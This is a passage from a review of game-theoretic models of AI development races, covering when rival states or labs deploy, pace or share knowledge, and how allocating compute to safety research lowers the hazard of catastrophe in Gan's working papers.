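Suppose that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, which would cost it e. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Its expected cost is then d + (1 − w − d)e, so deploying is better if

e > d / (w + d).

If a gamble has a 10% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of winning, the laggard takes it when enmity is above 0.2. If the chance of winning is only 5%, enmity must be above 0.67. A laggard that might still catch up without gambling has more reason to wait, so it gambles only at a higher level of enmity.

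A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. In another of the draft's examples, knowledge grows slowly, and a state that deploys its most powerful version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. When enmity is 0.95, a laggard with a 3% chance of winning per attempt deploys anyway, and the race ends in disaster about 41% of the time. If the laggard catches up first, both states can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk, and the overall chance of disaster is about 7%. When enmity is 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance of disaster is about 7% whether it is behind or level.

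The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han weakly supports this prediction, since falling behind seemed to encourage unsafe choices. The players risked only their own earnings, but Stafford and colleagues find that their results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

Other countries could in principle make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general policy. Helping a very weak laggard could make it just strong enough to gamble, whereas reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model.

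### Knowledge that lasts and the bargains it allows

In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing some of its knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons.

Economists often study promises of this kind with repeated games, in which players can punish a broken promise in later rounds. Stafford and Trager object that these models leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that persist from round to round. A threat that works once will work again if every round starts from the same position, but if knowledge accumulates, each discovery changes what the two sides would gain by breaking their agreement.

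Their law of motion is

A(t+1) = A(t) + X(t) + T(t).

A is a state's knowledge. X is 1 if the state's research produces a discovery in a given period and 0 otherwise, and T is any knowledge it receives from the leader. Knowledge never depreciates, so δ is zero. Knowledge brings both states income. At some unknown level of knowledge, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting benefit and imposes a lasting cost on the other. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

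Under the proposed agreement, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives the laggard one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. This deliberate spillover keeps the lead constant. If either side breaks the agreement, they race from then on.

In the draft's main example, the agreement works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader refuses to share however small its lead.

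Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge would work. The laggard makes no progress while the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the payments end, and a leader that expects this may never start paying.

This problem arises partly because knowledge lasts. If knowledge decayed by 10% a period and the leader made an average of 0.4 discoveries a period, its average lead over a rival that had stopped research would level off at 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the leader still feared a race enough at that lead, it might keep paying indefinitely. Decay could therefore make a simple payment more credible, although it would also slow progress towards transformative AI.

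Stafford and Trager find that knowledge-sharing can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, or the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. Their historical case is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The evidence from that case is mixed, because some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

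### The ordinary value of waiting

Uncertainty about the prize can be a reason to wait even if waiting doesn't improve safety. Suppose that deploying a technology costs 100 and the prize is worth 110 today. In a year the prize will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability. Deploying now brings a profit of 10. A developer that waits can deploy if the prize rises, for a profit of 60, and do nothing if it falls, so waiting is worth 30 on average, ignoring interest. If the possible values were 115 and 105, waiting would be worth only 10, the same as deploying now.

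A rival makes waiting less attractive. If the rival has a probability p of taking the prize during the year, waiting is worth 30(1 − p), and the developer should deploy now if p is above two-thirds. But competition does not always eliminate the value of waiting. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms in a winner-takes-all patent race may both hold back if the value of the patent is uncertain enough.

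Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that AGI is different because waiting does not protect a state from a disaster caused by its rival. In his model two states compete for a prize worth V, which follows geometric Brownian motion:

dV = μV dt + σV dZ.

The prize V grows at an average rate μ with volatility σ, and dZ is a small random change. The shocks are proportional to V, so the prize never becomes negative. If μ is zero and σ is 0.5 per year, a prize worth 100 today has about a two-thirds chance of being worth between 54 and 145 in a year. Both states compete for the same prize, so a shock changes what winning is worth but doesn't put either state ahead.

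Safety improves with time. After τ years of safety work, the chance that the system is safe is

π = 1 − exp(−λτ).

With λ = 0.3, each year of work removes about 26% of the remaining risk, so 78% of the original risk is gone after five years. Earlier work never loses its value.

### Why the catastrophe cancels out

Deployment costs I, and an unsafe system costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

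leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D. Subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state therefore prefers leading to following whenever V is above

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This preemption threshold does not contain D. But D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above

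V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

The "suicide region" in Tan's title consists of the values between V_P and V_S. In this region, a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. The next table gives an example in which I = 1, D = 10 and the winner takes everything. Its last column shows the prize needed to justify deployment if both states' losses count.

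| Years of safety work | Chance of a safe system | Preemption threshold | Leader breaks even | Both states together break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If the prize is worth 10 after one year, the leader expects to lose 5.8 and the follower 7.4, so leading is better. A larger D would increase both losses equally and widen the region. Tan concludes that if a serious accident convinced states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, that alone would not slow the race.

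Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. One way is to make each state deposit money before deploying and lose it if the system proves unsafe. A deposit of 2D would raise the preemption threshold to the value in the last column. Tan accepts that no state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would help. Sharing the prize would also work, though in the example the loser would need about 47% of it after one year of safety work.

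### When the catastrophe does not cancel

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. With a prize of 10 after one year, a state that expected its rival to wait would also wait, since deploying would bring an expected loss of 5.8. The race begins only if each expects the other to deploy. They could come to expect this by reasoning backward. If deployment will eventually be profitable, each state wants to act just before its rival, and the deployment date moves earlier until leading is no better than following. But this assumes that the states can deploy at almost any moment and cannot make a binding agreement to wait.

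The two payoffs also assume the rival would deploy at the same moment. If the rival instead deployed six months later and safety work continued in the meantime, the chance of a safe system would rise from 26% to 36%, and the follower's expected loss from catastrophe would fall by about 1.0. The preemption threshold would then be 7.8 instead of 3.9, and a larger D would raise it further. A frightening accident could therefore slow the race if states believed their rivals were not about to deploy.

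Tan shows that D matters when a state thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Its advantage from leading then increases by D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. In the example, a difference of ten percentage points adds 1, enough to offset the cost of deployment. The state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop its rival from deploying. A state that thought its rival's system would be safer would have the opposite incentive.

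Roussel and colleagues found that fear of catastrophe could make states pause, because in their model a pausing state would develop the technology safely if it won. In Tan's basic model, the danger is the same whoever wins. The models therefore differ in whether one state's restraint can make a catastrophe less likely.

### Do jumps and volatility matter?

Tan claims that his main findings would hold if the prize's value jumped or its volatility changed. This is true of the formulas for V_P and V_S, which do not contain μ or σ. He derives them by comparing payoffs at a single moment, so how V reached its current value does not matter.

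The random process does affect when states deploy. Suppose the prize is worth 2, its average growth is zero and the preemption threshold stays at 3.9. The chance that the prize reaches the threshold within a year is less than 0.1% with 20% volatility and about 29% with 80% volatility.

Jumps can also change whether deployment happens inside the region. If V moves continuously from below 3.9, it crosses the preemption threshold before it reaches the break-even value of 32.4, so states that deploy as soon as it crosses expect a loss. But a breakthrough could raise the prize from 3 to 40 at once, and the leader would then expect a profit from deploying. Deployment would still be too early for the two states together, who need a prize of 61.

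Tan acknowledges that the process would matter for calculating the best time to deploy or the value of waiting, and leaves both to later research. Those calculations are central to the ordinary theory. With an interest rate of 5% and no expected growth, a lone investor facing no risk of catastrophe should wait until the prize is worth 1.9 times the cost if volatility is 20%, and 4.3 times if it is 50%. At Tan's preemption threshold, the expected prize in a winner-takes-all race only equals the cost, whatever the volatility. His model thus assumes that preemption removes the value of waiting, and does not calculate how much would remain.

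### If early safety work went stale

Safety work in Tan's model never becomes obsolete. Suppose instead that it builds up a stock s, which grows by one year's worth of work per year and decays at rate δ:

ds/dt = 1 − δs.

The chance of a safe system is then 1 − exp(−λs). With δ = 0.2, five years of work would count as only 3.2 years, and the chance of a safe system would be 61% instead of 78%. The stock could never exceed 1/0.2 = 5 however long the states waited, so the chance could never exceed 78%.

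Without decay, the region in the example shrinks towards nothing as the states wait. With decay, it would run from about 1.6 to 8.0 after five years and then narrow towards a range of 1.3 to 4.2. More waiting would not close it unless safety research also became faster or its results lasted longer.

Decay would also reduce the benefit of a rival's delay. After five years of work, another six months would reduce each state's expected loss from catastrophe by 0.31 without decay, but by only 0.20 with it, so states would have less reason to let a slower rival go first. A lone developer could respond to decay by doing most of its safety work shortly before deployment, but a state that might have to deploy at any moment would need to keep renewing its work.

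## Capability racing ahead of a moving safety threshold

In Tan's model, each state's one big decision is when to deploy. AI companies release one system after another, so they have to keep deciding how fast to go. Fudenberg and Koh model two such firms, each of which can change its speed, pause or restart at any moment.

### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is pausing, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year of development at full speed. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier, A. The safety threshold, X, stands for the state of alignment research or for society's preparedness, and it advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The distance between them is

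D = A − X.

D grows by 1 − g a year if the leader races and shrinks by g a year if it pauses. A firm on the threshold can also stay there by pacing, which means developing at speed g.

The hazard of disaster is zero when D is zero or less. Above the threshold it is

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold and φ(D) is any further danger from being farther above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Because the hazard depends on distance rather than speed, a frontier above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause. A month earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had made nearly the opposite assumptions. There the danger comes from development itself and ends once both firms stop, but a firm that stops can never restart.

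Until a disaster, firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) per year, where α is greater than β and both are positive. Its profit therefore grows at rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's. Development has no direct cost. Firm i's expected payoff is

Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λ(t)) exp(αAᵢ(t) − βAⱼ(t)) dt,

where r is the discount rate, Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated by time t, and the integral runs over all future time. The discount rate must exceed α − β, or the profits of two firms that raced for ever without a disaster would have infinite value.

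### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, and that the firms start level on the threshold with profits of 1 a year. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β and they face the hazard from the start. If both pace, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no hazard. The two values are

racing: R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

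pacing: P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.4, pacing is worth 1/0.08 = 12.5 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ). Pacing lowers each firm's annual profit growth by three percentage points, from 5% to 2%, and removes the annual hazard λ. Pacing and racing are therefore worth the same when λ is 3%, and pacing is worth more at any higher hazard.

This comparison assumes that both firms choose the same speed, although each controls only its own. It still shows when permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that races from a tie on the threshold can be sure of at least R, because it sets the frontier itself and a slower rival only increases its profit. If R is greater than P, the firm will not agree to pace forever. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard at which it becomes worth more than racing.

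Racing is still an equilibrium at that hazard. Finding the hazard at which it stops being one requires separate values for α and β, say 0.07 and 0.02. When both firms slow from speed 1 to speed 0.4, each loses 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 of annual profit growth through its own slowdown and recovers 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 through its rival's. A firm that slows alone loses the 0.042 and recovers nothing. If its rival always races, even a leader, whose restraint reduces the danger for a time, will slow down only if the hazard is above 0.042.

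A leader that is 3 units ahead on the threshold can pace for almost five years before a racing rival catches up. If it then resumes racing, its payoff at a hazard of 0.04 is about 11.0, compared with 11.1 from racing all along. At a hazard of 0.06, its payoff is about 9.7, compared with 9.1. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger, because its rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

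### Three regions

A firm using the racing strategy goes at full speed in every position. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where the firms are. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader chooses its best response, which may be to let the follower catch up at once, race for a while first, or race forever. Firms that are level race below the threshold, pace on it, pause a little above it, and race forever far above it.

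Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is a Markov perfect equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and that racing is one when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

| Annual hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. "Racing only" and "pacing only" refer to a comparison of these two strategies, and the theorem does not rule out every other kind of equilibrium.

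A hazard too low to restrain the firms can still alarm everyone else. With a hazard of 0.02 a year, two racing firms have an 18% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, but they race anyway because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

At 0.04 both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Talking to each other might solve this trust problem, though antitrust law could be an obstacle. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, antitrust authorities or private plaintiffs in the United States could treat an agreement to pace as a plan among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

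### What happens to a lead

If both firms race, an absolute lead is permanent. With the numbers above, a firm that is 3 units ahead earns about 31% more than its rival as long as there is no disaster. Under pacing, the leader advances 0.4 units a year and the follower advances 1, so the same lead shrinks by 0.6 units a year and disappears in five years. Decay would instead shrink the lead by a constant fraction each year.

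The leader may let the follower catch up. At a hazard of 0.04, letting a follower catch up from 3 units behind is worth about 11.9 to a leader on the threshold, compared with 11.1 from racing. If the leader were more than about 12 units ahead, it would race forever, because the follower would take more than twenty years to catch up, and during that time the leader would give up growth without getting any restraint from its rival in return.

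Whether firms pause also depends on how far above the threshold they are. Two level firms at the same hazard will pause only if they are less than about 0.86 above it, which means a wait of about two years. If they are farther above it, waiting costs too much profit and still exposes them to danger, so they race forever. At a hazard of 0.06, the limit is about 1.97, or a wait of nearly five years. Of two pairs of firms with identical incentives, one could therefore pace and the other race, depending on how far they had gone before they considered slowing down.

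### Patience and faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh find that patience and faster safety progress both tend to favour pacing. Patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant, because r does not appear in either cutoff. It matters when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. If each unit of distance adds 0.0051 to the annual hazard and r = 0.10, the effective hazard is about 0.03, just enough for pacing. Lowering r to 0.08 raises it to about 0.035 and leaves the cutoffs unchanged.

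Faster safety progress lets firms stay on the threshold and still grow quickly, so they give up less by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.04, pacing is an equilibrium once the rate of safety progress, g, reaches 0.2, but racing remains one until g is above about 0.43. Between those values, a firm that expects its rival to race will still race. Raising g from 0.25 to 0.4 would therefore make pacing more attractive without giving either firm a reason to slow down first.

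If the hazard rises in proportion to distance above the threshold, even a g very close to 1 may not end the racing equilibrium. The extra growth from racing and the speed at which a racing frontier moves away from the threshold are both proportional to 1 − g, so the reward and the danger of racing both shrink as safety speeds up. As g approaches 1, they fall at the same rate, and neither comes to outweigh the other. With a constant hazard, the danger does not shrink in this way, because every distance above the threshold is equally dangerous.

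Suppose each unit of distance adds 0.0032 to the annual hazard, and r is again 0.10. At g = 0.4, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not. At g = 0.9, both are equilibria, and racing remains one however close g gets to 1. Faster safety progress therefore may not stop the firms from racing, but it does make the race safer. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.9 reduces the chance of disaster in the first twenty years of a race from about 32% to 6%.

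### Capability that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that a model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only L years after a firm develops it. A firm that breaks a pattern of pacing can then race in secret for L years and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. A longer lag makes breaking the pattern more tempting.

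With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.031, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is less than about 1.1 years. At 0.035, the limit rises to about six and a half years. Above 0.042, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would not want to race ahead even if its rival never responded. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. These results are for Nash equilibrium, a weaker test than Markov perfection. Racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and hazard, since a firm that starts level with a racing rival gains nothing by slowing down.

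Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an independent evaluator track their internal progress. The first step in Amodei's September proposal is similar. Holland & Knight describe it as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. In the model, however, this would deter a rival only if the rival learned what the evaluator found, so an evaluator who reported only to the company or to a regulator would not shorten the lag.

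In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Stopping is irreversible, so each firm would prefer to stop second. If detection is slow, the firms may race until there is a disaster. If it is fast enough and payoffs meet a further condition, both eventually stop, but they wait for confirmation and so race past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When firms are also unsure whether their rival is rational, faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium with early stopping, because firms lose less by waiting. When pauses are reversible, a firm that slows down first can speed up again if its rival does not follow, so moving first is less risky.

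### Threats, turns and the worst case

Markov strategies exclude punishment for past behaviour, but allowing it does not make pacing possible at lower hazards. Fudenberg and Koh consider a rule under which both firms pace until one deviates, and then both race for ever. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing is possible under such rules exactly when P is at least R, the same condition as before. This is again because a firm can secure R by racing, whatever its rival threatens.

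Below the lower cutoff, racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome when firms start tied on the threshold, provided that they discount the future enough. This requires r plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the worked case with a hazard of 0.02, the sum is 0.12 and the bound is 0.106, so no promise or threat could keep the firms from racing.

Cooperation can also be unsafe. If r + λ is less than α and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Both accept some risk of disaster in exchange for earning more than they would by pacing. The worked case does not meet the first condition, because r alone is greater than α.

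Fudenberg and Koh also derive a limit on the probability of disaster in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The argument starts from the racing payoff R that each firm can guarantee itself on the threshold. If a firm pauses instead, its rival still has good reason to avoid a disaster, and any caution it shows protects the pausing firm too. This may let a firm guarantee itself more than R. Using the higher guarantee in the same argument one step earlier can raise it again, and repeating the argument leads to a final minimum payoff. An outcome with too much danger would pay the firms less than this minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The limit has the form

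probability of disaster by time t ≤ 1 − exp(−Λ̄(t)),

where Λ̄(t) is the largest accumulated hazard that is consistent with the minimum payoff.

The result requires r > α and g > 0.5, so it does not cover the worked case with g = 0.4. It can also be weak where it does apply. If g is 0.6, the hazard is 0.06 and the other numbers stay the same, pausing does not raise the guarantee above R. The ten-year limit is then 45%, the chance of disaster if both firms race without stopping, although racing is not a Markov perfect equilibrium at those values.

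### Drift is different from decay

Nothing decays in this model, but the rising threshold has a similar effect, because capability that is dangerous today becomes safe if the firms wait. During a pause, the distance between capability and the threshold shrinks by the same amount each year, however large it is. If firms pause at a distance of 2 and g = 0.4, the threshold catches up in five years. If the distance instead shrank at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year, it would also shrink at 0.4 a year at first, but it would still be 0.74 after five years and would never reach zero. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the danger would then never end, so a pause would lose most of its value.

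Proportional decay would also limit how far a race could move the frontier from the threshold. In the model, a racing frontier moves away from the threshold by 0.6 a year without limit. If the distance instead grew by 1 a year and decayed at a rate of 0.2, it would level off at 5. Replacing the drift with proportional decay would therefore make a long race less dangerous and a long pause less effective in a model where danger rises with distance.

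The firms also cannot influence the threshold. They can wait for safety research, but they cannot fund more of it or save money by neglecting it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead makes safety depend on knowledge from AI companies' own research. A fixed and known g is also a strong assumption for a field whose progress is hard to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), another working paper, argues that proposals for pacing depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

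### If progress were random

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the time of a disaster is random. They do not analyse random progress in capability or safety, so the rest of this section is inferred from their equations, using the worked case with a constant hazard of 0.04.

Suppose two firms are pacing on the threshold when one of them makes an unexpected breakthrough. If its capability jumps by less than about 0.74, it does best to pause until its rival and the threshold catch up. After a bigger jump, it does better to race, and its rival races too. A single breakthrough worth about nine months of development could therefore permanently end cooperation that both firms had preferred. If the safety threshold jumped instead, the firms could race up to it and resume pacing.

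A firm may also be unable to tell whether its rival cheated or got lucky. Under the rule that punishes any departure with permanent racing, even a tiny breakthrough would start a race. The Markov pacing strategy is more forgiving because it does not depend on the past. Random progress could therefore make threats less reliable for sustaining cooperation than they appear in a model where every departure is deliberate.

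A breakthrough that ended the race would weaken threats in another way, because the punishment might come too late. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reports this effect in a model of rival states that cannot directly observe each other's compliance. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, they have less time to punish a rival that breaks its promise.

Small, continuous noise could make pacing worth less than racing even without a breakthrough. If random errors put firms that aim for the threshold above it half the time, their average hazard would be 0.02. Pacing would then be worth about 1/(0.08 + 0.02) = 10, compared with 11.1 for racing. Firms could avoid most of this danger by staying one unit below the threshold. Pausing for two and a half years to create that margin would reduce the value of pacing from 12.5 to about 11.9, so pacing would still be better than racing if the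 margin absorbed nearly all the errors. But each firm could then use up part of the margin without immediate danger, so the firms would need some way to stop each other from doing so.

A stalled threshold would be worse. If safety research stopped for good, firms on the threshold could stay safe only by pausing forever, which would be worth 1/0.10 = 10, so they would race instead. With g at zero, the cutoffs would rise from 0.03 and 0.042 to 0.05 and 0.07. A hazard of 0.04 would then move from the region with both equilibria to the one with racing only, and at a hazard of 0.06, where pacing had been the only equilibrium, racing would become one too. If the firms knew that the stall would end within about eight years, they would prefer waiting to racing. If they did not know, they would have to judge whether research was about to recover, and a firm that was more pessimistic than its rival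 might start racing first.

The firms might also be unsure where the threshold is. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) studies a similar problem for countries that could trigger a climate catastrophe by emitting too much. When the countries know the threshold and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, treaties can easily coordinate them. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this, but uncertainty about the threshold typically makes coordination collapse. This result may not carry over to firms choosing speeds, but it suggests that the pacing equilibrium's most fragile assumption may be that both firms know exactly when to slow down.

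## Safety knowledge that lowers later risk, and what happens if it depreciates

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model wait for a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead treats safety as a stock that AI companies build with their own computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines who should give up that computing power, and when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how fast rival companies develop AI. All three are unreviewed working papers that use the same basic equations.

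### Capability, knowledge and hazard

A company, or lab, divides its computing power K among capability research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i). K doubles every six months. Capability F runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. The three main equations are

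dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^½

dS/dt = σ y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] exp(−S).

In the first equation, quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research. The term φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by how much protection it gives. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard at every later moment. A lab that gives safety the usual 5% of its computing power adds σ to S each month. At any other share s, the monthly gain is σ multiplied by y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05). Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%.

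The hazard λ is the monthly rate at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and it has two parts. State risk, h(F), comes from having a system of capability F and lasts as long as the system exists. Step risk, k(F) dF/dt, comes from advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause ends step risk but not state risk. Slow development adds months of state risk and leaves total unprotected step risk unchanged, because the lab still makes the same total gain in capability.

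Slowing down therefore helps only if the lab learns enough in the extra time. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power and stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research produced no knowledge, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Assumed risks and a fitted rate of learning

Gan assumes that the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, when a lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and that the probability of catastrophe over those months is 75%. Both numbers are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe, and notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10%.

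The rate of safety learning, σ = 0.086 a month, comes from another judgement in the same example, that strict regulation could cut the 75% probability to about 40%. Gan interprets the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. A year of learning adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. The total hazard over the takeoff period then falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability.

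The same method would give σ = 0.060 if regulation could cut the risk only to 50%, and σ = 0.117 if it could cut the risk to 30%. The model's rate of learning is therefore derived from an opinion about how much regulation can reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

At full speed, safety knowledge S reaches 0.086 × 18 = 1.55, and the final hazard is about a fifth of what it would be without it. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in roughly the last three months, when capability rises fastest. Safety work done in the first year matters mainly because it lowers the hazard in those three months.

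### Why safety work should come early

Gan supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its half of the computing power, safety can then receive a constant 14.8%, nearly three times its usual share. Learning speeds up by 36%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

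Changing the timing lowers it further without costing customers more.

| Safety work paid for by customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% of computing power throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% once capability passes 0.3 | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51% |

In the case that starts from 25%, the best of these plans brings the risk down to 14%.

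Early safety work has two advantages in the model. The earlier knowledge is gained, the more months of development it protects. Customers also lose less service when a given share of computing power goes to safety early, because computing power is scarce and models are weak at the start. Learning depends on the share of computing power, not the amount, so 10% produces as much knowledge in the first month as in the last. The second advantage would be smaller if safety research benefited from the amount.

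The regulator could also take the computing power from capability research. In the baseline, this removes 25% more hazard per unit of computing power moved than taking it from customers, because slower progress also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays both better models and the point when capability research no longer needs its computing power. If customers could use all of that freed computing power at once, they would lose more from the delay than from having computing power taken from them directly. If they could use none of it, they would lose less from a cut to capability research.

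Gan finds that real labs may be on either side of this line. The answer switches to capability research when research takes more than 64% of total computing power, even if the freed computing power is fully used. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year. The other 73% includes free users and internal work, so research alone could be below 64%.

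### What competing labs do

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs each choose a constant share of computing power for capability research, while their safety share stays at 5%. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. When the labs race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a single rule bound all three and maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

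Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the racing speed is assumed rather than predicted. No strength of contest produces that choice if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12%.

The model adds an estimate of why the labs would go so fast. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. Labs discount the future by 0.25% a month, so together they would accept only 0.0025 of extra hazard to finish a month sooner. A lab that speeds up alone adds a third as much hazard as three labs speeding up together, so discounting would lead it to accept a speed at which one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.0075. The contest for the prize must account for the difference between 0.0075 and 0.083.

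Removing the contest, but not each lab's incentive to ignore harm to the others, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if that incentive is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, the labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

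Publishing every capability finding immediately would have the same effect as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all of the hazard that its research added to the shared frontier. Real open-source releases would have a weaker effect because they come late, leave some research private, and can be used by foreign rivals.

More safety work also has a limited effect if nothing caps the labs' speed. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk from racing would fall only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits.

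The common rule is extreme. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a 69-month takeoff period means spending less than 0.1% of computing power on capability research while total computing power grows almost 3,000-fold. The rule also lets safety knowledge build up for nearly six years with no depreciation.

### Knowledge that fades as models improve

Nothing in S wears out in the baseline. A method that halves the danger from the first model also halves the danger from the last. Gan relaxes this with the equation

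dS/dt = σ y(s) − d (dF/dt) S.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge depreciates as capability advances, not as time passes, so none of its protection is lost during a pause in capability research. Caballero and Jaffe found this kind of obsolescence in patents. Gan sets the depreciation rate d to ln 2, which means that half of the protection from knowledge gained at the start of the takeoff period survives to the end.

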